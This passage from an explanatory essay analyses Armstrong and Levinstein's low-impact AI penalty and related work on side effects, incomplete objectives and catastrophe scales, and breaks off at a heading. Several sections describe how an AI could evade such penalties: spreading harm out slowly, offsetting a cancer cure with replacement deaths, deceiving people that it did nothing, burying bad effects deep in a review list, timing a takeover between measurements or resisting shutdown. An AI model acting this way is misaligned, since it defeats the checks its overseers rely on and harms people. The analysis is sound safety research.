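Armstrong and Levinstein say the variables don't need to be measured precisely. This is true if the error is constant. If a program that counts buildings in satellite images always misses one in ten, it will miss one in ten in both of the AI's forecasts, and the comparison will still work.

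Random errors, by contrast, widen both forecasts and make them overlap. Statistical agencies revise GDP for years after their first estimate, so an AI that forecasts the first estimate has to allow for the error in it. The problem remains if the AI forecasts true GDP instead, because it learns about the economy largely from the same imperfect figures.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the total variation distance depends only on d, the size of the AI's effect divided by the standard deviation of the error. The distance is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. For small effects, this is about 0.4d. The table applies the formula to four variables. The errors are round numbers assumed for illustration, and the calculation leaves out other uncertainty about the future. Including that uncertainty would make the distances smaller.

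| Listed figure | Assumed error | What one AI does | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population of a country of 50 million | 500,000 people | Causes 1,000 deaths | 0.0008 |
| GDP of a $30 trillion economy | $300 billion | Removes $1 billion | 0.0013 |
| Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere | 0.1 parts per million | Runs a 1,000-megawatt data centre on gas for a year | 0.0018 |
| Buildings in a country with 20 million | 400,000 buildings | Puts up 100 factories | 0.0001 |

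The carbon dioxide row uses an assumed emission rate of 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour for a gas plant, which comes to about 3.5 million tonnes over the year. Raising the atmospheric concentration by one part per million takes about 7.8 billion tonnes.

With μ set to 5, as in the earlier paperclip example, the thousand deaths would lower the AI's score by 0.004 points, so it would accept them for an extra 0.01 points on its task. Even the whole American data centre boom, which by Furman's estimate raised GDP by 0.3%, would give a distance of only 0.12 if GDP were uncertain by 1%.

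Choosing different variables would help more than making the totals more accurate. A country of 50 million people might have about 1,200 deaths a day. If that number normally varies by 100 or so, a thousand extra deaths on one day would be ten standard deviations, and the distance would be almost 1. The same killings would be obvious in the daily count even though they are undetectable in the population figure. But if the AI spread them over a year, they would add fewer than three deaths a day, or 0.03 standard deviations. A penalty based on the largest daily deviation would barely increase, which gives the AI a reason to do its damage slowly. The designers could add longer totals, such as deaths per year, although these vary more than daily totals.

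Local variables also make an effect easier to detect. A hundred new factories are a negligible change among 20 million buildings but a large one in a single district. Each small area and short period has less noise to obscure an effect, which is a better reason to track millions of variables than the number of cells is. This only helps if the AI's forecasts are accurate enough, and they are likely to be worst in places where nobody keeps good records.

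### Many agents with small effects

Suppose each of 10,000 agents raises the same variable by a thousandth of a standard deviation. Each agent alone produces a distance of about 0.0004, but together they raise the variable by ten standard deviations, which is too large a change to attribute to chance.

This assumes that the agents all push in the same direction. If each agent were equally likely to raise or lower the variable, independently of the others, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical total would be only a tenth of a standard deviation. The effects of agents that share a design are less likely to cancel. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that many agents run on the same underlying language models, so an alignment failure in a widely used model spreads to every agent built on it. It also says that the structural risks of large-scale deployment are mostly theoretical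 and have not yet materialized.

The penalty doesn't measure this total, because each agent loses points only for its own thousandth of a standard deviation. When the last agent starts up, the variable may already be far from its normal level, but that agent's penalty is as small as the first one's.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to the others, so that it plans as if they were not there. This helps when AIs can replace one another. Suppose two AIs have the same job, and each will do all of it if the other fails. Without this indifference, each AI predicts that the job would get done without it, so it counts its own impact as close to zero, however much the job changes the world. An AI that ignores its partner expects the job to remain undone if it stays off, so it counts the job's effects as its own.

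Indifference does much less to limit effects that add up. Ten thousand agents that ignore one another still have a distance of 0.0004 each. The designers could instead treat all the agents as a single AI with a single start signal and compare a world where they all run with a world where none of them do. The distance would then be almost 1. This would change what the agents do only if something chose their plans jointly, because one agent that holds back hardly lowers the shared penalty. A company could perhaps arrange this for its own agents, but not for its competitors' agents.

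## How can the agent do its task if the task moves a listed variable?

### Cancelling a success

Suppose people ask an AI to cure cancer, and its list includes the world's yearly deaths, population and hospital income. A cure will change all three. Cancer causes roughly 10 million deaths a year, so if the AI can forecast yearly deaths with a standard deviation of 1 million, a cure that reaches everyone lowers them by ten standard deviations. The total variation distance for that variable is almost 1. If the population forecast has a standard deviation of 50 million, the extra survivors add 0.08 in the first year. If hospital income falls by 5% and its forecast has a standard deviation of 2%, that adds 0.79. With a separate penalty for each variable, R is 1.87, and nearly all of it comes from the AI doing what people asked.

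The AI can lower this penalty by cancelling the effects of its own success, which researchers call offsetting. For example, it could cure cancer and release another disease that kills as many people and costs hospitals as much to treat. In a 2016 talk at Stanford, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky described an AI that cures a patient's cancer and then makes sure the patient still dies, to keep the planet's death statistics the same. The AI might also trick people into thinking it had done nothing.

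The table compares four plans with μ set to 0.4. The task scores are assumed, and the highest possible penalty with three variables is 3.

| Plan | u | R | u − 0.4R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure cancer openly | 0.95 | 1.87 | 0.20 |
| Cure cancer and replace the deaths | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Take over the world to make sure of the cure | 1 | 3 | −0.20 |

With a longer list, the penalty would count the new disease, but it would also count more consequences of the cure, such as higher pension costs and lower sales of cancer drugs. The agent benefits from offsetting whenever it removes more of the penalty than it adds.

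*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* demonstrated offsetting in a small simulation. An agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell off the end and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase was a departure from the baseline. Under several penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected its points and put the vase back on the belt. These penalties measured which situations or goals the agent could still reach. Every version that counted gains as well as losses, as Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty does, led to offsetting.

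### Changing the baseline

The offsetting stopped when the agent compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, instead of with never having acted. Under this "stepwise" baseline, once the cure is out, the baseline includes the cured patients, so killing anyone adds to the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same baseline but penalizes only changes for the worse, which requires knowing what counts as worse.

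But a stepwise baseline also removes the agent's reason to undo its side effects. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks*, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. Similarly, an AI that opened a waste valve while making its cancer drug would have no reason to close it. Naiff and Goel think some short-term offsetting may be desirable because people want temporary disruption undone.

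The AI should undo effects that only helped it do the task, such as the open valve, and leave alone those that are part of the task, such as the patients' survival. *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* suggests keeping the original baseline and rewarding every state in which the task remains done, so the AI would earn the reward only while the patients stayed alive. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the AI ignore the harm that comes with those states, that many tasks have no clear finishing state, and that an AI that keeps earning rewards after it finishes has a reason to resist being shut down. The reward also protects only the patients, so the AI could still hold total deaths constant by killing other people.

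### Lowering μ until the AI acts

If the designers keep the original baseline, they can look for a value of μ at which the AI finds the cure worth its penalty. Leaving offsetting aside, the open cure in the table beats doing nothing when μ is below 0.95/1.87, or about 0.51. The takeover beats the open cure when μ is below (1 − 0.95)/(3 − 1.87), or about 0.044. Between these values, the AI cures cancer openly, as its designers want.

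This range shrinks if the AI can hide some of the takeover's effects. If the takeover's R is 2 instead of 3, the safe range runs only from 0.38 to 0.51, and designers who halved μ from 0.6 to 0.3 would skip it. If the takeover's R is 1.95, there is no safe range, because the takeover becomes better than doing nothing before the open cure does. In general, a safe range exists only if

R(takeover) / R(cure) > u(takeover) / u(cure).

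Armstrong and Levinstein feared a sudden jump to disaster. Smaller steps make that jump less likely, but nobody knows beforehand how narrow the range is, and if the range is empty, no step is small enough to prevent the jump.

Armstrong and Levinstein's greater worry is that the AI may often have no option between doing nothing and having a large impact, as with the AI whose success would move the stock market. People might report and discuss even the fact that an AI has done something, and this could affect AI development, economic policy and philosophy. They would almost certainly notice a cure for cancer.

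Offsetting makes this method even more dangerous. The plan that replaces the deaths beats doing nothing once μ falls below 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, which is more than 90 times the threshold for the open cure. Designers who started with a very high μ and lowered it carefully would therefore get the offsetting plan before the open cure.

### Leaving the message out of the comparison

Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people usually know much more about the good they want from an AI than about the harm it might do. The designers can therefore make an exception for the good. Suppose the AI's job is to send out one message, O, with the recipe for a cancer drug. If the AI stays off, a random generator writes a message instead. The penalty becomes

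R = max over w of |P(V_w|X, O) − P(V_w|¬X, O)|

This method compares the world in which the AI wrote the recipe with one in which the generator happened to write the same recipe. In both worlds doctors test the drug, deaths fall and hospitals lose income, so these changes add nothing to the penalty. The AI now loses points if it releases a replacement disease to offset the drug's effects, because nobody releases one in the world where the generator wrote the recipe.

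The comparison depends on a coincidence. A generator that picks each character at random from 26 letters and a space has about a 1 in 10¹⁴³¹ chance of producing a particular 1,000-character recipe. The formula still works, but a sensible AI might conclude that somebody had tampered with the generator. As with the sick politician, it would then be comparing itself with an abnormal world. Armstrong and Levinstein also consider putting a chatbot, a human or a simulated human brain in the box, so that a coherent message would be less surprising. If the designers did this without making an exception for the message, the AI would have a reason to imitate the chatbot perfectly and do nothing more.

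Because of the exception, the penalty doesn't cover the effects of the message itself. If the recipe makes a slow poison, it makes the same poison in the world with the lucky generator, so the penalty is zero. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this. They aim to block the AI's other ways of influencing the world and confine the risk to the message, which they say can still be very dangerous.

Another scheme splits the task between two AIs. To aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, one AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other supplies the vertical. Each is scored only on worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds anyway, so supplying a correct coordinate has little impact. Two AIs could also each name one of two cancer drugs that work only in combination. An AI that slipped something dangerous into its half would lose points, because that half could do harm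 by itself. But neither would lose points for a pair of drugs that were deadly only in combination. The scheme also fails if the AIs can observe each other, since each would have to act as if the other were off while seeing it run.

### Comparing only worlds where the task succeeds

The designers can also make the exception for a result instead of a message. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that recommends one of a thousand stocks. A year later, the owners make an announcement, A, if the chosen stock has outperformed all the others. If the AI stays off, a random process picks the stock, so the chance of the announcement is 1 in 1,000. The penalty compares P(V_w|X, A) with P(V_w|¬X, A), so it covers only worlds in which the owners make the announcement.

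Suppose the AI's advice raises the owners' chance of picking the best stock from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. An ordinary penalty would count a change of 0.499 in whether they hold the best stock. The new penalty counts no change, because it compares only worlds in which they hold it. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump", because it makes people more likely to get something they might have got anyway. But if the AI made its stock win by sabotaging the other 999 companies, the penalty would be high, because the result would look nothing like a lucky pick.

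The announcement is easier to define than getting rich, but an AI with the goal of bringing it about could fake it. Here the AI gains nothing by doing so, because it loses points if the world looks different from how it would look if the announcement happened with the AI off. In that case, the announcement is good evidence that the owners really did pick the winner.

Armstrong and Levinstein want success without the AI to be reasonably likely, so that the worlds in the comparison are not too unusual. The odds put a limit on how unusual they can be. For any disaster D,

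P(D|¬X, A) ≤ P(D|¬X) / P(A|¬X).

With odds of 1 in 1,000, a disaster can be at most a thousand times as likely in the lucky worlds as in the world without the AI. Taylor et al. (2016) describe a related design, the quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best 1% of its possible actions. This makes any one action at most a hundred times as likely as under a purely random choice. Taylor et al. say the main difficulty is finding a way to choose actions at random that is safe and still solves the task often enough.

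For cancer, the method could work if researchers had a thousand candidate drugs, knew that one was effective and needed to choose which to test. It does badly if there is almost no chance of finding a cure by luck. Suppose the chance of a real cure without the AI is 1 in a trillion, and the chance of a mistaken announcement is 1 in 10,000. Then only about one in 100 million worlds with an announcement contains a real cure. Deaths have not fallen in the other worlds, so the AI again gains points by keeping deaths constant.

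The formula also leaves out what the AI does in worlds where it fails and no announcement comes. The designers could cover this case by adding a comparison between worlds without an announcement.

### Exempting the expected consequences

A more direct remedy is to tell the AI not to count the consequences that people expect from a cure. Taylor et al. think the main problem with Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal is that it can't separate intended consequences from side effects. In their example, an AI builds a house for someone and then keeps that person out, because living there would affect the person's career and the local economy. They expect the problem to be especially serious for large tasks such as curing cancer.

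Taylor et al. suggest exempting whatever happens because the AI achieved its goal. Lindner and colleagues similarly propose that the AI must not interfere with the consequences of reaching its goal but may offset its other effects. Such an exemption requires a causal model of the AI and its surroundings, and it is unclear how to apply it to tasks with no distinct goal state. With a good model, the fall in deaths, the growth in population and the hospitals' lost income would all be exempt.

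Some terrible consequences would also be downstream of the cure, such as the destruction of crops if the cure is an engineered virus that keeps spreading. Taylor et al. acknowledge that downstream effects don't correspond perfectly to acceptable ones. A badly built house may collapse, which is an unintended effect downstream of building it. Spending money on materials is acceptable, even though it isn't downstream of the house being built.

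The designers therefore have to decide which consequences are acceptable, and how much of each. If they exempt yearly deaths, the AI can kill people without any penalty for the deaths. They could instead expect 10 million fewer deaths and penalize any departure from that figure. But if the cure saves 12 million people, the AI can avoid the penalty by killing 2 million others. Exempting any fall of up to 12 million would remove that incentive, but the AI could then save 12 million people and kill 12 million others without leaving the permitted range. The designers would have to specify who may live longer and why, which requires the value judgments that the list was supposed to avoid.

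### Letting people review the largest changes

An impact measure could still be useful if it only flagged changes for people to review. Before acting, the AI would rank its predicted changes from largest to smallest, and people would decide which were acceptable. Lindner et al. suggest treating a high penalty as a signal that the designer should give feedback, and Taylor et al. want the AI to ask its operator about possible effects. In the cancer case, reviewers would quickly approve the fall in deaths and the drop in hospital income. If they also found a sharp rise in kidney failure, they could stop the plan. The measure would not have to distinguish good changes from bad ones, and the AI would have no reason to offset changes the reviewers had approved.

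A catastrophic change could rank too low for anyone to check. A cure for cancer would change the number of deaths in every age group in every country. With 200 countries and 18 age groups, that alone is 3,600 entries. If the reviewers have time for 500, they may never reach an entry about an engineered virus that is expected to infect 30 people in its first month. Grouping entries with the same cause would shorten the list, but the reviewers would then depend on the AI to identify the causes correctly. Ranking by size also works badly for changes that start small and grow, unless the AI forecasts far enough ahead. And if the AI can earn its point only when the reviewers approve, it gains by choosing plans whose worst effects appear far down the list.

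## Does keeping the listed variables steady protect what is not listed?

People who review an AI's predicted changes see only the variables on the list. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that keeping these steady will protect everything else too, because an AI could hardly do great harm without disturbing at least one of millions of variables. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a related question mathematically. It examines what happens to the things people care about when an agent's objective leaves some of them out.

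### A world with a shared limit

In their model, a state of the world consists of L numbers, called attributes, one for each thing people care about. People's utility rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, and once they are all in use, an agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The designers give the agent an objective that mentions only J of the L attributes, and the agent changes the world step by step to score as high as it can on that objective.

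Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a company that recommends content to users and cares about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention, modeled as a limit of 100 on the sum of the squares of the four values. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the company puts only A and B in the agent's objective. As the agent works, utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls below its starting value. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

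### What the theorems prove

Theorem 1 covers any continuous objective that increases with every attribute it mentions and omits at least one. If the world settles into a final state while an agent optimizes such an objective, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, so the state would not be final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this outcome need not be bad, since the minimum may be tolerable and the mentioned attributes may have gained more than was lost.

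Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility must form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, any incomplete objective of the same kind eventually drives utility down to any given level, however low, provided that an unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. If the condition fails, there is some incomplete objective that an agent can pursue to the end while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

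The proof starts by choosing a minimum acceptable utility. Among the states that meet this minimum, one scores highest on the agent's objective. The agent can beat that score by lowering an attribute the objective doesn't mention and using the freed resources to raise those it does. An agent that keeps improving its score must therefore eventually exceed the highest score of any acceptable state, and every state that scores higher is unacceptable.

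In a world with two attributes, a small gain in one can require a large loss in the other. Suppose A and D both start at 0, the agent earns points only for A, and the shared limit is eᴬ + eᴰ ≤ 2. The agent can bring A as close as it likes to the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.6931472), but the closer A gets, the more D falls for each further gain. When A is 0.5, D is about −1. When A is 0.69, D is about −5.1, and when A is 0.6931, D is about −9.3. The last 0.0031 units of A therefore lowered D by more than four units. If D could not fall below −1, the loss would have stopped there, which is why the theorem needs a low floor.

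Neither theorem applies directly to a low-impact AI. In both, the agent's score keeps rising as it raises the mentioned attributes. Armstrong and Levinstein's AI instead has a bounded goal, and its penalty gives it a reason to keep the listed variables where they would have been anyway. The proof of Theorem 1 also relies on the agent always having a use for more resources, which may not be true of an AI whose goal is a single paperclip.

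Proposition 2 in the same paper is closer to Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal. It assumes that the agent keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly at its starting value and values the mentioned attributes as people would in those circumstances. The agent's score then equals people's utility in every state it can visit, so raising the score benefits people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite that proposal as an early attempt to achieve this by restricting changes to the world as a whole. They expect it to remain hard to do robustly, because there are presumably many unmentioned attributes and nobody knows what they all are. The proposition therefore describes the benefit of a perfect impact penalty, and we don't yet know how close a list of coarse variables can come to one.

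### Two attributes held steady and one ignored

The content company example can also test the list. The figures here adapt the example and do not appear in the paper. The company starts with A = 2, B = 4, C = 4 and D = 8, whose squares add up to 100, and no attribute can fall below zero. The agent's task is to raise A. B and C are on the list, with a penalty strong enough to keep them at 4, and D is not on the list.

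| What the agent does | A | B | C | D | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| Raises A as far as possible | 8.2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16.2 |
| Raises A to 4 and takes only what it needs from D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7.2 | 19.2 |
| Raises A to 4 and wastes the rest of D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Nothing, because D is on the list too | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 18 |

With no cap on A, the agent turns all of D into revenue, even though B and C do not change. Utility first rises to about 19.7, when A and D are both about 5.8. It then falls back to its starting value of 18 when A reaches 8 and D has dropped to 2. People end up worse off than if the agent had done nothing only when it uses the last 2 units of D to gain another quarter of a unit of A. A weaker agent that could not push A past 8 would have done no harm overall.

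With a cap of A = 4, the agent needs to take only 0.8 units from D, and people gain 1.2 units of utility overall if it takes no more. But once A reaches 4, the agent gets the same score whether D is 7.2 or 0, so the cap gives it no reason to leave the rest of D alone. If it wastes the rest, utility falls to 12. This is lower than with no cap, because the uncapped agent at least turned D into something people valued.

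Adding D to the list protects it but also blocks the task, because all of the users' attention is already in use. The agent could still do the task if it found a way to raise the limit from 100 to 112. It could then bring A to 4 and leave the other three unchanged, for a utility of 20. A list that covered everything people care about would therefore allow only tasks that use spare resources or make better use of existing ones.

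### Why an agent might use up what it does not need

One reason for an agent to use up D is extra certainty. Suppose the agent scores 1 if A reaches at least 4 and 0 otherwise, and that A lands near the value the agent aims for, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the agent aims for 6, it succeeds with a probability of 99.997%, and D is still about 5.7. If it aims for 8.2 and uses up all of D, its chance of failure drops to about 1 in 10¹⁷. This adds only 0.00003 points to its expected score, but using up D doesn't lower that score, so an agent that maximizes it will use up D.

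Another reason is that the easiest method may be wasteful. Someone who cares only about getting a few fish may throw dynamite into a reef. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an agent may waste any amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny increase in its score, the best result designers can guarantee is no gain for themselves, which they get by switching the agent off at once.

The results are better for an "efficient" agent, which never chooses a state if another would score at least as well while changing no attribute more and at least one attribute less. In the table, it would take 0.8 units of D and stop. But this definition counts changes to every attribute, including those that the objective does not mention, so an agent with no information about D could not apply it as a rule. Designers would have to hope that the least disruptive method was also the easiest.

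If the agent is efficient, designers can also choose an objective that makes its trades beneficial. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's "sensitivity" as, roughly, the utility gained by giving it a little more of the shared resource. At the start of the example, A's sensitivity is 0.25 and D's is 0.0625, so moving resources from D to A raises utility. Their sensitivities become equal when A and D are both about 5.8, and moving more resources from D to A after that lowers utility. Each step can be an improvement if people revise the objective often enough and the agent changes the world slowly enough for them to react.

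The paper's strongest result combines these revisions with Proposition 2. At each step, the agent trades only between the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the others constant. Under the paper's assumptions, the world then converges to the best possible state, which in the example has all four attributes at 5 and a utility of 20. The procedure requires people to know every attribute and how much they currently care about it, whereas a value-neutral list was supposed to work without that knowledge.

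### When harm spills over onto the list

A list can protect something that isn't on it if the agent cannot harm that thing without also moving a listed variable. Suppose, for example, that the list includes a river's flow and the harvest from nearby farms, but not the fish in the river or the wetlands beside it.

The river's flow and its fish have a shared cause, since rain is good for both. If the agent considers draining the river to cool its machines, it predicts a change in the flow, and the penalty for that change also protects the fish. The farms and the wetlands share a resource, the river's water. A dam upstream would dry out the wetlands, but it would also ruin the harvest, so the agent has a reason not to build one.

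These links can break when an agent intervenes directly. Suppose the flow and the number of fish have a correlation of 0.9 over many years of records. If both follow bell curves, the number of fish in years with average flow is within about 0.85 standard deviations of its average 95% of the time, so the flow predicts it well in those records. An agent can still net every fish in the river without changing the flow. The correlation came from the rain, and the records cover only years in which nobody removed all the fish. Similarly, an agent that controls the sluices can water the farms and let the wetlands dry out. High correlations among economic statistics offer no more protection if an AI can change one quantity without acting through whatever made them move together.

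A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a positive correlation between a proxy and the real target under ordinary conditions is only limited evidence that maximizing the proxy will maximize the target. Designers need to test a proxy under the interventions and selection pressures it will face. The paper adds that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that whether one does depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

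*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses when maximizing a simplified measure does harm. One of its examples is GDP, which people use as a stand-in for welfare. For an impact penalty, the danger is that GDP might stay the same while welfare collapses. If an AI made many people ill and they spent their holiday money on medical treatment, total spending might hardly change.

Some variables would change however the agent caused the harm. If the list included sales at the local fish market, removing the fish would reduce those sales whether the agent used nets, poison or a dam. To hide the loss, the agent would have to bring in fish from somewhere else, which takes effort and may disturb other variables. Variables that depend on the thing at risk are therefore better than ones that are merely correlated with it. However, a designer is unlikely to think of listing fish sales without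 having already thought of the fish.

### How strong does the link have to be?

For an AI with a bounded goal, even a very weak link to the listed variables may be enough to protect an unlisted one. In the example above, using up the rest of D gained the agent only 0.00003 points. Suppose the designers give each listed variable its own penalty and set μ to 5, as in the earlier paperclip example. For small effects, the penalty for one variable, before multiplying by μ, is about 0.4 times the size of the shift in standard deviations. If using up D shifted any listed variable by 0.00002 standard deviations more than the modest plan did, the extra penalty after multiplying by μ would be about 0.00004 points. That is more than the agent would gain, so it would leave the rest of D alone.

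This is probably the best argument that keeping the listed variables steady also protects things that are not listed. Almost anything an AI could do on a large scale would shift some listed variable by that much. But the argument needs very precise forecasts, since ordinary simulation errors could easily hide a shift of 0.00002 standard deviations. It also assumes that the agent loses nothing by sparing D.

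Sometimes an agent can spare an unlisted thing only by disturbing a listed one, which adds to its penalty. If the river is on the list and the groundwater isn't, an agent with waste to get rid of would do better to pour it into the ground. In such cases the penalty gives the agent a reason to harm whatever the designers left out.

With a different starting point for the content company, this can wipe out the benefit of a task. Let A = 2, B = 8, C = 4 and D = 4, so the squares still add up to 100 and utility is still 18. The agent could raise A to 4 by taking resources from B, which is plentiful. B would fall by only 0.8, and utility would rise to 19.2. If B and C are on the list and D is not, the agent takes the resources from D instead. D falls from 4 to 2, which cancels the gain in A. Without a list, the agent would have had no preference between taking from B and taking from D, so listing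 B made the worse choice certain.

### Before and after a takeover

Armstrong and Levinstein picture the list as a box that the AI has to stay inside. An unlisted variable is a direction in which the box has no walls. In the content example, the penalty holds B and C steady but lets the agent move D anywhere between 0 and 8. Constraining other variables as well would not help unless they were linked to D.

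An AI that already controlled the world could set the listed variables itself, so almost none of the links between listed and unlisted variables would hold. For example, if it ran every pump and sluice on a river, it could keep the flow exactly as expected after everything in the river had died. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want to use the list to detect the AI before it gains that much control. To gain it, the AI would probably have to buy equipment, hire people and use networks that others control, and each of these steps could disturb prices, wages or electricity use.

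The protection depends on whether the list includes variables measured during the takeover. If the list recorded prices only once a year, in December, an AI could seize control in January, restore normal prices by December, and receive no penalty for the months in between. The faster the AI can act, the closer together the measurement dates must be.

An AI may also be able to do serious harm without first gaining much power. For example, it could poison one village's well without controlling the world economy. Even if a takeover would leave traces, that gives little protection against small, local harms, so the designers would have to rely on local variables for those.

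### Worse than doing nothing

The result of a partial objective can range from a small loss to a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues propose a scale for this, with two reference points. The "baseline value", V∅, is how good the future would be, by the designer's preferences, if nobody deployed the agent. The "orthogonal value", V⊥, is how good a future would be if it had nothing to do with those preferences. A result V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

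V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

At η = 0, the agent has done no better than if it had done nothing, and at η = 1, it has undone all the benefit people get from having shaped the world to suit themselves.

They explain the orthogonal value with the computer game Minecraft, in which players build things from blocks. Suppose a designer has spent a long time building a city. A world of random blocks, or of only air, has no city, so it has roughly the orthogonal value. A malicious agent could do much worse by building a city the designer detests, such as one full of giant spiders if the designer has a phobia of them. The orthogonal value is meant to represent what happens when an AI pursues something else and destroys what people value as a by-product. Unlisted variables face the same danger.

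Marklund and colleagues originally defined the lower reference point as the result of a highly competent agent pursuing an unrelated goal. They dropped that definition because it relied on assumptions about what such an agent would do to its environment. Under the new definition, anyone who claims that a partial objective leads to catastrophe has to show that it does.

Suppose a world with all four attributes at zero stands in for the orthogonal value in the content example. The agent that raises A without limit then causes a loss of 1.8 out of 18, so its result is 0.1-catastrophic. The agent that reaches its cap and wastes D causes a loss of 6, which is 0.33-catastrophic. These losses stay moderate only because D cannot fall below zero and the penalty keeps B and C steady.

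A small simulated world in the same paper shows that a standstill can also do harm. The world is a 48-by-48 grid with one place people want to reach and another they want to avoid. People have already moved close to the good place and would keep moving towards it. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from where people already are and 3.7 from the progress still to come. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that froze this world in its starting state would lower the value to 4.1, which is about 0.47 on the scale. Measured against the switched-off baseline, the missing progress would count as an impact, but only in the listed variables. An AI could still halt progress in something unlisted, such as a line of medical research that has not yet produced results.

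### Can an agent with complete coverage still do harm?

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, asked what happens when the objective mentions every attribute. They were partly answering Neth, who had pointed out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only objectives with something missing. In their model, the agent's score rises with each attribute people care about, but it may trade them off differently. They prove that, if the range of possible attribute values is bounded, some objective of this kind leads to a utility of η or lower exactly when the "Pareto frontier" contains a point that bad. The Pareto frontier consists of the states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. (Here η is a level of utility, unlike in Marklund and colleagues' scale.)

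One example is a restaurant agent whose objective rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. That objective can still be highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody.

In the content example, the worst points on the frontier have one attribute at 10 and the others at 0, for a utility of 10. An agent that valued all four attributes but gave A a hundred times the weight of each other attribute would end with a utility of about 10.3. That is much worse than the 16.2 left by the agent that ignored D but had to keep B and C steady. Holding a variable in place protects it even if the designers are badly wrong about its importance, which is an advantage of a strong impact penalty over an objective meant to add up everything people value.

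Cross and colleagues also show that a single error in an objective can lead an agent to cause a disaster. In their example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, which gives four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. An agent that values the other three settings correctly but gives the crash the highest value will cause the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and one wrong value can still be enough to cause a crash. Similarly, an AI that maximizes u − μR will choose a terrible plan if that one plan moves no listed variable and scores slightly higher than the rest.

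These results prove that disastrous objectives exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that the proofs don't show how often training would produce one. Some of the objectives in the proofs are contrived, such as one that matches human values everywhere except for a narrow spike at the worst possible state. But a list of variables can produce similar errors without being contrived, because every missing variable makes some harmful plans look harmless.

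They conclude that designers should limit how hard an agent optimizes, for instance with quantilizers, instead of relying only on getting the objective right before deployment. In the example where A was uncertain, an agent that stopped as soon as it was 99.99% sure of success could aim for about 5.9 and leave D at about 5.8, close to the best result available with B and C held at 4. But it would still be indifferent to D, so it could reach the same 99.99% by a method that destroyed D.

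## What have experiments with many tracked features or goals shown?

No published experiment appears to have tested the proposal itself by giving an agent a long list of coarse variables, penalizing it for changing their probabilities, and checking what happened to everything else. Armstrong and others suggested toy problems in 2012, in the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, but nobody seems to have tested the proposal on those either. The closest experiments use short lists or track goals instead of variables, and the earliest ones take place in tiny simulated worlds.

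### From variables to goals

Armstrong and Levinstein took the step from variables to goals themselves. To measure how much it matters whether the AI came on, they suggest taking a large set of goals and checking whether its presence changes the expected value of any of them:

R = max over u′ and S of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

Here u′ is one of the goals, E is the expected value, and S is any subset of a large set of facts that could be true whether or not the AI is on. One goal might be to have as many people as possible alive in 2050, and another to keep Jupiter's moons as they are.

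Tracking variables is a special case of this. If a goal is worth 1 when the Shanghai index closes in a certain bin and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of that bin. If the set has one such goal for every cell, and the designers leave out the facts, the formula gives the paper's original penalty. If the set instead has one for every *group* of cells, the formula gives the total variation distance.

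Conditioning on the facts can reveal changes that a separate penalty for each variable misses, such as an AI making 100 coin flips all come out the same way. If the first flip is "yes", the second has a 0.5 chance of also being "yes" without the AI and a chance of 1 with it, so R is at least 0.5.

The facts can also bring back the problem of chaos. Christiano's argument about the sneeze and the hurricane relied on the AI being unsure about the other events that affect the weather. If the facts include all those events, then given some selection of them, the sneeze determines whether the hurricane happens. The formula takes the maximum over every selection, so it would assign the sneeze a large impact. The designers would have to leave such facts out.

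The designers would also have to choose the goals. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest having the AI, or another superintelligence, pick a class of goals that probably contains everything people do or might care about. The designers would then add a variety of other goals to guard against unforeseen weaknesses, and remove any goal that directly concerns whether the AI is on. This relies on a machine's knowledge of human values, which the list of variables was meant to make unnecessary. The goals also need a common scale, because multiplying all of a goal's scores by 1,000 leaves its ranking of outcomes unchanged but multiplies its contribution to R by 1,000.

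### Relative reachability

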